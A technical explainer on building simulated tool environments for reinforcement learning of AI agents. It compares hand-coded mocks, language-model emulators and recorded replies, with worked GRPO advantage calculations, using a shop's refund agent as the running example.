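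During training, only about 4% of attempts met an error in the environment. This is consistent with the reviews, because the figure includes only visible program failures, while reviewers also count faults in tools that the agent never calls. The figure also excludes the most harmful bugs for the refund agent. For example, a mock that accepts a second refund returns a well-formed reply, and nothing in the logs looks wrong. Even the visible errors do some damage, because AWM scores the affected attempts 0, the same as attempts in which the agent itself failed.

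A more capable generator still produced services with bugs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the services, 99% of the programs ran, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5. Reviewers found bugs in 89% of Claude's services and 83% of GPT-5's, although Claude's had fewer bugs per service.

### Models that check each other's work

The pipeline behind *CUA-Gym* adds the missing test of behaviour. One model, the Plan Agent, studies the real product through web research and screenshots and writes a detailed specification. A second model writes the application. A third tries every button and field in a browser and reports each difference from the specification. The second model then revises the application and the third tests it again, until the third finds no more differences.

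This process should catch a refund button that does nothing, but it would not catch an error in the specification, because the third model compares the application only with the specification, not with the real product. If the Plan Agent missed the rule that a charge can be fully refunded only once, the application can pass every test and still refund the customer twice.

Wang and colleagues apply a stricter separation to the tasks. One model prepares the starting state and an example of the correct final state. Another writes the grader from the task description and the two states, without access to the first model's scripts, so the grader cannot just check that the agent repeated that model's steps. A task must have a grader that can tell the two states apart, and must then pass a vote by several models and a trial run by an agent.

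The result is 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of them mocks and 16 real desktop programs. Reinforcement learning on about 10,900 selected tasks raised the smaller of two models from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop use, and from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, a test of web browsing. The larger model gained 10.4 points on the first test and 2.0 on the second. These gains can't be attributed to the mocks alone, because training also used the desktop programs and began with imitation of successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. WebArena's websites are also self-hosted copies, so the smaller gains there show transfer from one set of copies to another and don't show how the agents would do on live sites.

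A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to use clones of websites, but that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means having a model write the program with little review. This is one person's impression, and the evidence from AWM supports only the part about bugs. Most of its services contain bugs, but agents trained on the services improved their overall scores on three outside benchmarks.

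How useful a mock is depends on what the agent has to learn. A buggy mock can still teach an agent to read a tool's description, fill in the arguments and use one reply in the next call. To teach it when a refund is wrong, the mock needs correct refund rules, which a model can code as easily as a person can if somebody supplies them. For the payment service, it makes sense for the developer to write the table of conditions and record the real replies, and for the model to write the code and invent the customers.

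### Whether a matching interface is enough

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) require less of a mock in *ClawEnvKit*. They define an environment as a task in ordinary language, an interface made up of the tools and a log of every call, and a set of scoring rules. They leave out the transition rule. They argue that an agent faces an unlimited variety of situations, but the software behind the tools is only a few small databases in memory, and the starting data fixes their contents. A model can therefore write a valid environment without working out how the state will change. By this definition, any mock that offers the same calls as the real service and logs them can stand in for it.

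The approach is cheap. Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each. In ClawEnvKit, however, an environment is a single task with its data and scoring, usually on top of a mock service that already exists in a library. AWM has ten tasks per service, and its price works out to 6 to 8 cents per task, about the same as ClawEnvKit's. Li and colleagues also report that their tasks match or exceed human-written ones in coherence and clarity, but these qualities don't measure how closely the mock follows the service.

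The problem with the definition is that two refund mocks can share an interface and still behave differently. Suppose one contains all four rows of the refund table and the other contains only the last. Both offer the same tools, accept the same arguments and keep the same log, but the full mock returns an error for the second refund and the other reports success. Scoring can partly make up for the missing rows. ClawEnvKit lets a task forbid certain calls and sets the score to 0 if the agent makes one, so a task about an existing refund could forbid refunding. The agent would then learn not to repeat a refund, but only in tasks where somebody anticipated the mistake, and it would never see the error that the real service returns.

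ClawEnvKit's mocks return errors at random on 25% of calls, so an attempt with four calls has about a 68% chance of hitting at least one. Retrying is usually the right response to a random failure, but a `charge_already_refunded` error means the agent should stop and look at the earlier refund. An agent trained only on random errors may learn to retry in both cases.

Undocumented rules are the hardest to include in a mock. *ClawsBench* documents 65 surprising behaviours of real services, found only by comparing replies. ClawEnvKit checks that a generated task is well formed, covers the request and has a solution. If the task needs a new service, ClawEnvKit also calls the endpoints and asks the user to confirm the result. None of these steps involves the real service. Barber and Denain point out that a product's maker knows its edge cases best, which is one reason for AI labs to work with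 software companies.

AWM leaves out login by design. Its tasks assume that the user has already logged in, its databases contain no passwords or access tokens, and every call acts for user number 1. Wang and colleagues accept that their agents get no direct training in access control and might read or change data without permission. In a real shop, the agent's key might let it view charges but not refund more than $100 without a manager's approval. A mock can imitate this with one more table and one more condition, if the developer thinks to add them.

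Generated data tends to be tidier than real data, because the model that invents the records usually also invents the tables and the tasks. A real payment account may contain charges that an older system imported with fields missing, or two customer records for one person. Adding records like these to a generated mock is a good early test. It will often break the mock, since unhandled inputs were the largest group of bugs in AWM. The shop can copy the patterns from its own database and replace the names and amounts.

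Real services also change after the developer copies them. A frozen mock keeps a training run consistent, but the agent may learn the names of fields that no longer exist by the time of release. Li and colleagues recorded their real replies within two weeks of testing their agents, but a long training run would soon exceed that gap. The shop can send the same recorded calls to the payment company's test mode every week and update the mock when a reply changes. Most of the 200 carriers have no test mode and little documentation, so the shop has nothing to check a mock of them against.

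## Letting a language model answer the tool calls

An emulator may work even when the shop knows little about a small carrier, because a language model's training text describes many parcel services and the model can fill the gaps from those.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a customer complains that order 4417 has not arrived, and the agent calls a tool named `track_parcel`. The emulator's prompt might contain the following:

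| Part of the prompt | Content for this call |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Act as this carrier's tracking service, answer only in the given format, and stay consistent with earlier replies |
| Tool description | `track_parcel` takes a tracking number and returns a status, a place, the time of the last update and an expected delivery date |
| Example reply | A reply that the shop once recorded from a similar carrier |
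| Hidden facts | The parcel has been at the Leeds depot since Monday 9 March because the label lacks a flat number |
| Date | Thursday 12 March 2026 |
| History | The agent's earlier calls to this carrier, with the replies |
| Call | `track_parcel`, with the number NP-20931 |

The emulator might then write:

`{"status": "held at depot", "place": "Leeds", "updated": "2026-03-09 16:40", "expected": null}`

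The place and the day come from the hidden facts, and the field names follow the tool description. The model made up the time, since the prompt doesn't specify one. The reply leaves out the reason for the delay, as a real carrier's reply might, so the agent still has to find out that the address is incomplete.

The hidden facts also give the grader a known answer. Without them, the emulator could place the parcel in Leeds in one attempt and on a delivery van in the next, and a grader with a fixed answer would mark some correct reports wrong.

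*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator built at Apple whose prompt has most of these parts. The prompt contains the tool's specification, the call's arguments, the date and time, an invented user's contact details, and the earlier calls to the same application with their replies. It contains the agent's task instead of hidden facts.

Giving the emulator the task helps it invent data that make the task possible. If the user wants everything over $20 removed from a shopping cart, the cart has to contain such items. But the emulator can also make its replies agree with the customer's complaint. If every parcel reported lost really is lost, the agent may learn to issue refunds without checking the tracking. Lee and colleagues address a related problem with a rule that the emulator's lists must include items unrelated to the task, so that the agent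 has to pick out the right one.

Before each call reaches the emulator, ordinary code checks it for missing arguments, wrong types and values outside the permitted range. If it finds an error, it returns a preset message, so the same malformed call always gets the same response. A second program checks the format of the emulator's reply. If the call was a look-up, the emulator's model then checks the reply against the history in a separate prompt. A rejected reply goes back to the emulator with the reasons, and the attempt ends if the emulator runs out of retries.

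Only about 4% of calls were retried, but 1,201 of the 10,509 attempts in one of the two data sets ended because the emulator could not produce an acceptable reply or ran out of time.

Calls that change data skip the check against the history, because Lee and colleagues regard the replies as simple acknowledgements and wanted to avoid doubling the cost. The refund agent's emulator could therefore report a parcel as delivered and later accept a request to redirect it, and the acknowledgement would pass because its format is correct.

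### Large, small and all-purpose emulators

The simplest way to get an emulator is to prompt a large general model. Simia, the system in which o4-mini invented a customer's date of birth, works this way. Li and colleagues capped the emulator's context at 60,000 tokens (word fragments) and let the agent take up to 40 turns per task. The prompt includes a sample attempt to show the emulator what typical replies look like, and somebody has to obtain that sample first. The shop could record one for its main carrier, but the emulator would probably then imitate that carrier's replies when emulating the other 199.

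A developer can instead train a small model to emulate tools. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, trained a general model with 1.5 billion parameters to emulate more than 20,000 tools from about 300 fields. They wanted to avoid the delays of real services, such as a web search that takes two to three seconds and allows 100 queries per minute. The abstract reports that the emulator is much faster than real tools, with comparable output quality.

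To make the training data, a language model first proposed fields such as finance, then subfields, then tools with their arguments and reply formats. The team added tools from two existing collections and removed near-duplicates. A language model then wrote sample calls and replies for each tool, and the team kept only the pairs that passed checks for correct format, consistent arguments, and a reply that fit the call.

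Other examples place the call at the end of a conversation, so that the small model learns to use earlier context. These examples get an extra check that the call follows from the conversation, but this check does not specifically test whether a look-up shows a record that an earlier call created.

Ren and colleagues also generated deliberate mistakes: wrong types, missing arguments, arguments that do not exist, and values of the right type that make no sense. These train the emulator to reject a malformed tracking number, but they do not cover a well-formed request that fails because of an earlier event, such as a claim on a parcel for which the carrier has already paid compensation. Since a language model wrote all the replies, the small emulator learned that model's predictions of how a tool behaves. Those predictions may be close to the real behavior of a weather service or a currency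 converter, but they may be less accurate for a regional carrier, because little has been written about how it words its statuses.

The third design hands the entire environment to one model. In TRUSTEE, the system from *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, a free model with eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, does everything except act as the agent:

1. It receives a random handful of tool descriptions, between one and ten, and writes a task for them. The task consists of a user with a certain level of expertise, a goal, an opening message and a list of tools that the agent should need.
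2. The agent sees only its instructions, the tools and the opening message. When it calls a tool, the eight-billion model writes the reply, and when it writes to the user, the same model answers as the user.
3. At the end, the model reads the whole attempt and scores it 1, 0 or −1.
4. If the average score of a batch rises above 0.5, the next tasks get harder, and if it falls below 0, they get easier. Harder tasks involve more tools, vaguer users, shorter instructions for the agent and stricter scoring.

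Training used eight GPUs, four of which ran the simulated environment. The strongest result came from training the untuned version of Qwen3-8B. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use, this agent went from solving no tasks to solving 7.88% of them, while none of the other training methods compared made meaningful progress. The agent had the highest score on five of the six test sets.

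A model can train an agent at least as strong as itself, the paper argues, because the environment has information the agent lacks, including the user's goal and the expected tools. The environment's verdicts can therefore teach the agent something new, but only if that information is right. If the eight-billion-parameter model misreads a tool description, the same error can enter the task, the replies and the score.

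The paper also argues that an emulator does not have to reproduce the real world, as long as its replies are reasonable and consistent. If an agent looks up the weather in Seattle, it matters more that it picks the right tool, passes the right city and reads the reply correctly than that the invented report matches the actual weather. The paper cites ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on emulated results about as successfully as on real ones.

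This argument works for parcel tracking up to a point. Whether a parcel is in Leeds or Bristol doesn't matter to the agent's training, but the meaning of a status such as "label created" does. At some carriers, the shop may have printed the label without ever handing over the parcel. An emulator that always treats the status as proof of shipment would be reasonable and consistent, but it would teach the agent to refuse refunds that customers are owed. Searching is also more forgiving to emulate than filing a claim or issuing a refund, since a search changes no records.

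### A record that disappears

An emulator has no database. If the agent creates a record, that record exists only as text in the emulator's reply. To answer later calls correctly, the emulator has to find that text again and work out what follows from it.

Suppose the agent asks the carrier at step 3 to search for a missing parcel, and the emulator replies that it has opened claim C-881. In steps 4 to 8, the agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks the charge, asks the customer for her full address and tracks the parcel again. At step 9, it lists the open claims on the parcel before telling the customer what will happen next. The emulator returns an empty list, which is a normal reply for most parcels, whereas a mock would return the stored row for C-881.

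The agent concludes that its claim did not go through and files another. If the grader gives 0 for duplicate claims, the emulator's error also affects the training update. Suppose that all eight attempts file the first claim correctly. Four of them check at step 9, and in two of these the emulator loses the claim, so the agent files a duplicate. The other six attempts earn 1. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The average advantage is then −0.58 for the four attempts that checked and +0.58 for the four that did not. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to verify its own work.

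A claim like this can be lost because the developer cut the history to keep the prompt short, or because the model had the full history and overlooked one line. Some systems also lose claims because they store the first reply to each call and return it whenever the agent repeats the call. An agent that listed the claims at step 2, when there were none, would get the same empty list at step 9.

Lee and colleagues try to prevent such losses by giving the emulator every earlier call to the same application and telling it to preserve changes, keep totals consistent with past actions and avoid using deleted items. In their example, a food delivery cart contains five items and comes to $126.00. The agent removes the two that cost more than $20, and when it opens the cart again, the emulator lists the other three with a total of $67.96. The sums are correct, including an 8.5% tax that the emulator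 applied each time without stating the rate.

Limiting an emulator to one application shortens the prompt, but some changes in one application should also appear in another. If the agent issues a refund through the payment service, the shop's order system should show the order as refunded. An emulator of the order system that is given only its own history would have no record of the refund.

To measure how well the emulator kept track of earlier changes, the team took 1,000 successful attempts with 26,716 emulated calls and had a newer model judge every reply. It accepted 96.0% of them, so an average attempt contained about one faulty reply. But most calls don't depend on an earlier change. Among the 469 look-ups that did, the judge accepted 88.7%, so about one in nine was wrong. The error rate across all attempts is probably higher, because the sample excluded attempts that a filter had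 already rejected and the judge may have missed errors.

The team also measured how much the results improve when the emulator keeps track of the history. They generated a second set of training data with an emulator that saw only the tool's specification and the current call, then trained seven small and medium-sized models on each set and tested them on two outside benchmarks. Models trained with the history-aware emulator did better in all 28 comparisons. On the normal test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications such as shopping and payments, a model with nine billion parameters completed 25.2% of tasks before training, 58.7% after training with the emulator that had no history, and 74.5% after training with the history-aware one.

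About two thirds of the improvement therefore did not need an emulator that tracks changes. The agent can learn to read specifications, fill in arguments and plan a sequence of calls even when the replies contradict each other. But on OfficeBench, a test of office work across several applications, the emulator that did not track changes made two of the seven models worse than they had been without training on the easier tasks.

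These figures come from models trained to imitate successful attempts by a stronger agent. Much of the benefit came from that agent. When the team deleted its written reasoning from the data, the nine-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld fell from 74.5% to 56.1%. Imitation also protects the model from the checking problem in the worked example, because a judge removes unsuccessful attempts instead of turning them into negative advantages. A one-in-nine error rate on look-ups after a change could do more harm in reinforcement learning.

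### Scoring emulators against programs

A model judged the replies in *Simulate to Generalize*, so it could have missed errors that models commonly overlook. EnvSimBench avoids this by comparing emulators' predictions with the results of programs. Liu and colleagues had an agent use 191 generated mock services and recorded each call's reply and the data before and after the call. They then chose 400 of these calls, from 167 services. An emulator's prediction of the reply, or of the data after the call, counts as correct only if it matches the program's result exactly.

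The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven general models, and the score of a four-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task.

| Changes the call should make | Calls | Reply right, seven models | Data right, seven models | Data right, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, including calls that fail | 100 | 66–84% | 99–100% | 99% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% | 58% |
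| 3–6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% | 23.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% | 12% |

A model that always predicted no change would also get the near-perfect scores in the first row. On a larger set with 100 calls at each number of changes, the models got the data right for 53–81% of calls with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five. Accuracy rose a little at seven changes because some of these calls repeat a single simple change, such as blocking a holiday home for each day of a week.

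In one call, a customer returns rented equipment, and the program updates four fields and adds a log entry. All seven models got this update wrong, and four of them independently set the equipment's status to the same plausible value, which does not appear in the code. Among failed updates that involved three or more changes and should have added a new record, the models left out the record in 68–79% of cases. The claim in the parcel example is such a record.

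Exact matching makes some errors look worse than they are. Many updates store the time of the call, which no emulator can read from the code. For six of the models, 23–28% of the failed larger updates included such a value. A timestamp a few seconds off would rarely matter in training. One model scored low on replies partly because it tended to return the bare error message without the structure around it.

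The test is easier than real emulation in other respects. The emulator gets the current data before every call, so it never has to keep track of the claim from step 3. It also gets the code, which the shop does not have for any carrier, so a carrier's emulator would have to guess the rules as well as apply them.

The specially trained model did somewhat better than the best general model, getting the data right for 45.3% of all calls compared with 42.3%, a difference of 12 calls out of 400. It learned from 6,230 examples mixed in roughly the proportions found in the source services. When Liu and colleagues trained only on calls that change data, the overall score for data rose to 47.5%, but the model wrote the wrong reply to every call that should have changed nothing. In an earlier, smaller run, adding worked reasoning to the training examples lowered the score from 35.0% to 30.3%. Letting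 the general models reason before answering raised their best score only to 43.5%.

The trained model also replaced a group of much larger models in the pipeline that produces the mock services. With it, 204 services passed the quality threshold, up from 191, at less than a tenth of the cost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this check overlaps with the model's training data, so it is not an independent test.

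These results are fairly encouraging for tools that only look things up, but they are a strong argument for using a program when a tool's calls should change several records at once. Most of the refund agent's calls to a carrier are look-ups, so parcel tracking, unlike filing claims, is close to the best case for an emulator.

### What emulation is good for

An emulated tool needs a description but no code, so a developer can add one in minutes. Lee and colleagues started from 12 broad subject areas and generated 65 applications with 1,062 tools, each of which needed only a specification. To test whether variety itself helps, they trained the nine-billion-parameter model on sets of attempts that covered different numbers of subject areas but always contained 3,524 attempts. Its combined score on the two benchmarks rose from 62.5% with three areas to 67.7% with all twelve. An agent that must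 deal with 200 carriers might benefit similarly from 200 differently worded tracking tools, even if none of them is accurate in detail.

Emulators can also produce rare events on request. Real services seldom produce them when the developer needs them, and a mock needs a rule for each kind of problem. With an emulator, the developer changes the row of hidden facts so that, for example, the carrier recorded the delivery at the wrong house, the parcel is stuck in customs, or two parcels share a tracking number. Each of these can become a training task without any programming. The developer does have to supply the facts, because if the prompt only asks for a realistic problem, the emulator generates one and the grader again has no fixed answer.

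### How a failing emulator shows itself

**Invented records** are the easiest failure to test for. The developer calls the tracking tool with a number that no carrier has issued. A real service reports that it cannot find the parcel, but an emulator may make up a sender, a route and a delivery date. In EnvSimBench, a call requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also returned a complete set of figures for Sony. If every tracking number returns a parcel, the refund agent won't learn to question a mistyped one.

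**Replies that are too helpful** are harder to spot, because they make training go well. In a case from Simia, an agent tried to create a calendar event that the application would not accept. The real test environment returned a short, fixed failure message. The emulator replied that the event overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the time and earned the reward. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be one for learning to schedule meetings. But an agent used to such explanations may not know what to do after release, when a carrier returns only an error code. The emulator may also accept a claim without the proof of purchase that a real carrier would demand, and the agent might even persuade it to do so.

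The model can also produce **errors that never occur on the real service**, for the same reason that it produces plausible details. In EnvSimBench, one call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for latitudes wrongly treated as invalid, including 38.75, and a fourth rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was supposedly complete already, although the data in the prompt listed it as in progress. Invented refusals like these may teach the refund agent to avoid a call that works or to repeat one that it should make only once.

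To look for the last two problems, the developer can test the emulator against the few carriers whose replies the shop can record. The emulator gets a description of each carrier as thin as the one the shop has for a small carrier, and the developer compares how often each side returns an error and how much its error messages explain. A fixed script can test for lost records by filing a claim, making five unrelated calls and then listing the claims. The share of runs in which the claim is missing, say 10 of 100, is a rough estimate of how often training will punish the agent for checking.

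## Keeping replies repeatable

GRPO computes an attempt's advantage as A = (r − μ) / σ, where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in its group (omitting the small constant added to σ). Training uses this advantage as a measure of how well the agent acted. If an emulator answers the same call differently in two attempts, part of the difference in their rewards is luck, but training still adjusts the model to it.

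### Choice and luck in the reward

Let c stand for the agent's choices in an attempt, meaning what it would do after each possible reply. For one task, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

Var(r) = Var(E[r | c]) + E[Var(r | c)]

The first part is how much the average reward differs between sets of choices, which is what training should learn from. The second is how much the reward varies when the choices stay the same, which comes from the tools and the grader.

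Suppose the refund agent has to file a claim for a lost parcel, and the real carrier accepts only claims with proof of purchase. Suppose also that an emulator applies this rule inconsistently, accepting 90% of claims with proof and 50% of claims without. If the grader gives 1 for an accepted claim and 0 otherwise, and half the attempts attach proof, the average reward is 0.7 and the variance is 0.21. The agent's choice to attach proof or not accounts for 0.04 of that variance, and randomness in the emulator's replies accounts for the other 0.17, or about four fifths. With a mock that always applies the rule, the variance would be 0.25, all of it due to the agent's choice.

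A group of four attempts might then look like this:

| Attempt | Claim | Emulator | Advantage | Mock | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With proof | Accepts | +1 | Accepts | +1 |
| 2 | With proof | Rejects | −1 | Accepts | +1 |
| 3 | Without proof | Accepts | +1 | Rejects | −1 |
| 4 | Without proof | Rejects | −1 | Rejects | −1 |

Attempts 1 and 2 make identical calls. With the emulator, the update makes those calls more likely because of attempt 1 and less likely because of attempt 2. The two adjustments cancel, so the model learns nothing about proof from the group.

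Claims with proof do succeed more often, so this kind of luck averages out over many groups, but the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing. Even in a group of eight, with four claims that have proof and four that don't, the claims with proof would do no better about 17% of the time. Luck that depends on the agent's choices never averages out. If an emulator loses earlier claims, for example, checking them lowers the agent's reward however many attempts the developer runs.

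Dividing by σ makes luck most harmful when the attempts are alike. Eight attempts with identical calls and equal rewards produce no update, but if an odd reply makes one of them fail, that attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. With K successes among G pass/fail attempts, each success gets √((G − K)/K) and each failure gets −√(K/(G − K)), so a single lucky success among eight gets +2.65. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that updates are noisy when successes are this rare, because the model often has only one successful attempt to learn from.

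Scores on a scale have the same problem. If a model judges eight equally good attempts and gives four of them 0.79 and four 0.81, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed outright. *RC-GRPO* (2026) warns more generally that nearly identical rewards produce advantages that are close to zero, noisy, or both.

Developers can also reduce the effect of luck by changing the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict at each point in an attempt how likely the attempt is to succeed. If a tool returns a disastrous reply, the prediction falls at that point, and the agent's later words are penalized less for the failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends PPO for agents whose tools are unpredictable, but estimates that it needs about twice as much memory as GRPO. The critic also has to learn which replies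 are disastrous, so it is usually simpler to make the replies repeatable.

### Where the randomness enters

| Option | What varies | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real service, local copy | The clock | Start every copy at the same fixed time | Logins and security certificates may stop working |
| Real service, local copy | Random identifiers | Generate them from a seed | Changes to the software; the agent may guess the next identifier |
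| Real service, hosted | Network faults | Retry, then discard the attempt | Extra attempts; no practice with faults |
| Real service, hosted | The interface and the data | Record replies and replay them | Recordings go out of date and cover only some calls |
| Mock | Invented data, identifiers, the clock | One seed and one simulated time per task | Very little, but every attempt meets the same flaws |
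| Emulator | Choice of words | Always take the likeliest word, or store replies | Less variety; stored replies can go stale |
| Any, with a model as grader | The score | Check with code, or average several scores | More programming, or more model calls |

A seed is a starting number for a random generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Seeds make mocks the easiest of the three kinds of tool to control, provided the mock's code takes the time and all its random numbers from the developer's settings. A snapshot fixes a real service's starting data, but the service's clock starts running again when the copy does.

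Random identifiers also interfere with stored replies. If each attempt creates a refund with a different identifier, the call that later looks up the refund also differs each time, so no stored reply will match it.

Always choosing the most likely word does not guarantee that an emulator's replies are repeatable. The prompt contains the earlier calls, so if two attempts describe the same lost parcel in different words, the emulator may respond differently to the same later call. Even identical prompts can produce different replies, because model servers process requests in batches and the make-up of a batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculations.

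### One list of replies per task

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* makes the same argument for its fully emulated environment. If the same call in the same state can return different replies, the advantage estimate becomes inconsistent, and the updates can differ in size or even sign.

Its remedy is to keep a list for each task that pairs every call (the tool's name and arguments) with the emulator's reply. When the agent makes a call, the emulator's prompt includes the whole list. If the list contains a call with the same meaning, the emulator returns the stored reply. If not, it writes a new one, and the system adds the pair to the list. The emulator checks the list and replies in a single pass through the model, with no separate search step.

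The list fits in a prompt because each task has its own small set of tools, 4.1 on average. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each could produce at most 160 entries, and the average after training was 30.1. The list makes only the tool replies repeatable. The same language model also plays the user and scores the attempts, and its output in those roles can still vary.

The paper reports that the list significantly improves training stability but doesn't measure the effect. Its experiments vary the emulator's size, the number of example attempts behind the grading criteria and the information hidden from the agent, but none trains an agent without the list. The trained models improved substantially on outside tests of tool use, but the list, the tasks and the grading may each have contributed to that.

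The paper measured the grader's consistency by having it score attempts at 100 tasks six times each at several stages of training. The grader's scores for the same task agreed more closely as training went on. The paper attributes this to its detailed grading criteria. Another possible reason is that a better-trained agent produces fewer borderline attempts.

### When the state has changed

If saved replies are matched only by tool and arguments, an agent that looks up the claims, files a new one and looks them up again will get the old reply, without the new claim. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error for a coding agent that reads a file, changes it and gets the old text when it reads the file again.

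Sharing the list across attempts causes another error. Suppose one attempt files claim C-881 and then lists the open claims, and the system stores a reply containing C-881. Another attempt that lists the claims without filing one will get the same reply. The agent may then tell the customer that a claim is already open, and the grader will mark it wrong for relying on the reply.

TVCACHE avoids both errors by comparing the entire sequence of calls. It keeps a tree of the call sequences from earlier attempts at the same task, and returns a stored result only if the current attempt has made exactly the same calls in the same order. If only the first part matches, it copies a sandbox saved at that point, if one exists, and runs the remaining calls in the copy. Otherwise it runs the whole sequence in a new sandbox.

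Developers can mark tools that never change anything, and TVCACHE then leaves calls to them out of the comparison. For the refund agent, tracking a parcel would not affect the match, but filing a claim would, so a list of claims requested before filing and one requested after would be separate cache entries.

On average, the store supplied the reply for 14–25% of calls in command-line tasks, 33% in database queries and 64% in questions about videos. Calls with free-text arguments matched least often, because a small difference in wording counts as a different call. In the best case, the median time per call fell from 18.7 to 2.7 seconds, though much of the saving on command-line tasks came from preparing sandbox copies in advance. During training, rewards stayed close to those in runs without the store.

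The guarantee assumes that a result depends only on the sandbox's state and the call's arguments, which is not true of a live carrier. If the first call to a carrier times out and the system stores the timeout, every later attempt that matches will also receive the timeout. A developer should therefore store only replies that the service produced. The sequence comparison can also work for an emulator, but fewer calls will match, so the emulator will have to generate more new replies.

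### Recording real tools before training

Developers can also record a live service's replies in advance. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) trains an agent to spot misleading combinations of images and text using slow, specialised models, whose varying replies caused problems in training. Before training, GPT-5-mini attempted each example five times with the real tools, and the system recorded their replies. During training, a tool call returns a reply recorded for the same example and tool, even if the arguments differ. The recordings covered every call, and an attempt took 6.5 seconds instead of 40.3.

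Ignoring the arguments may be acceptable when every call concerns the same picture. With parcel tracking, though, a mistyped number would return the right parcel, and the agent would never learn to copy numbers carefully. *CacheRL* (2026) first looks for a saved reply that matches both the tool and its exact arguments, but if it finds none, it matches on the tool alone, so the same problem can arise.

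In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle missing matches more strictly. They had a strong model explore 993 real tools and recorded each call and reply. They then wrote tasks backward from the recordings, so that each task's correct answer appears in a reply the system can replay. Replaying recorded replies matters for weather and stock-price tools, whose replies change over time, and for a fortune-telling tool whose replies are random.

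During training, a call identical to a recorded one returns the recorded reply. For a similar call, a language model returns a recorded reply if the meaning is the same, writes a new one if only a minor detail differs (such as the file format), and otherwise returns an error. In tests with 124,765 calls, the system replayed a recording for 51.5%, generated a reply for 13.8% and rejected 34.7%. Generated replies can still differ between attempts, so the method reduces randomness but doesn't remove it.

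The rejections may discourage the agent from finding a valid solution that nobody recorded. Lu and colleagues found that about 24% of the calls in successful attempts differed from the recorded solution, so the agent can still succeed in other ways. They also found that calls in failed attempts were usually very different from any recorded call, which suggests that most rejections were correct.

Training with these recordings raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 28.1% to 41.5% on Firefly's own test tasks, and from 49.1% to 62.7% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Building the data set cost about $47,000, or roughly $9 per task. The method suits tools that only look things up, because Lu and colleagues excluded every tool that keeps state or needs a login. The payment service does both, so they would have excluded it.

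### Variation on purpose

An agent that always sees the same customer with the same $80 charge may learn the answer instead of the procedure. The developer can vary the customers, amounts and earlier refunds between groups of attempts, while giving every attempt within a group the same starting data. A task that repeats later in training can use a new seed, provided the grader works out the correct answer from the data that seed generates.

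It is also worth training agents to handle tool failures. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) injected tool failures into tests of seven models, and scores fell in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 percentage points. But random failures make scores depend partly on luck again, because an agent that retries blindly can score well if the failure happens to clear, and a sensible agent can score badly if it doesn't.

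*Bench2Robust* assigns each attempt one of three scenarios at the start, which fixes what the agent can still achieve. In the first, retrying works. In the second, one tool stays blocked throughout and the agent has to use an alternative. In the third, every route is blocked and the agent should pass the problem to a person. Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 60% chance of a clean reply, with at most five random failures per attempt and at most two in a row on the same tool.

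Reinforcement learning under these conditions raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on retail tasks with failures from 20.1% to 26.4%, while its score without failures stayed at about 64%. The untrained model did better on the tasks with failures, scoring 36.9%, when its prompt included notes on which tools could replace others and how often errors cleared.

In *Bench2Robust*, a call that times out never takes effect, so retrying is always safe. But a real payment service may issue a refund and then fail to deliver its reply. If the refund agent practises only on timeouts like those in *Bench2Robust*, it may learn to retry without first checking whether the refund was issued.

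All attempts in a group should also face the same scenario. If four attempts can succeed by retrying and four cannot succeed at all, the advantages mostly reflect which attempts got the easier scenario. To make random failures match across attempts too, the developer can calculate each one from the group's seed, the tool's name and the number of times the attempt has called that tool. If the failures came from a single random sequence instead, one extra look-up would shift every later failure in that attempt.

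In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) mix attempts with and without injected problems in the same group but calculate their advantages separately. If three of four clean attempts and one of four disturbed attempts succeed, a joint calculation gives every success +1 and every failure −1. Separate calculations give the disturbed success +1.73 and each disturbed failure −0.58, so training rewards the agent more for succeeding despite the injected problems and penalises it less for failing when they occur.

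They start with mild problems and increase the difficulty and the number of disturbed attempts, up to half the group, as the agent adapts. With an eight-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks, the average success rates were:

| Training | Test with problems | Test without problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No injected problems | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Problems in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
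| Clean and disturbed attempts mixed | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Injecting problems into every attempt gave worse results than injecting none, even on the test with problems. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the separate calculation, because the run with problems in every attempt also had no clean attempts to learn from.

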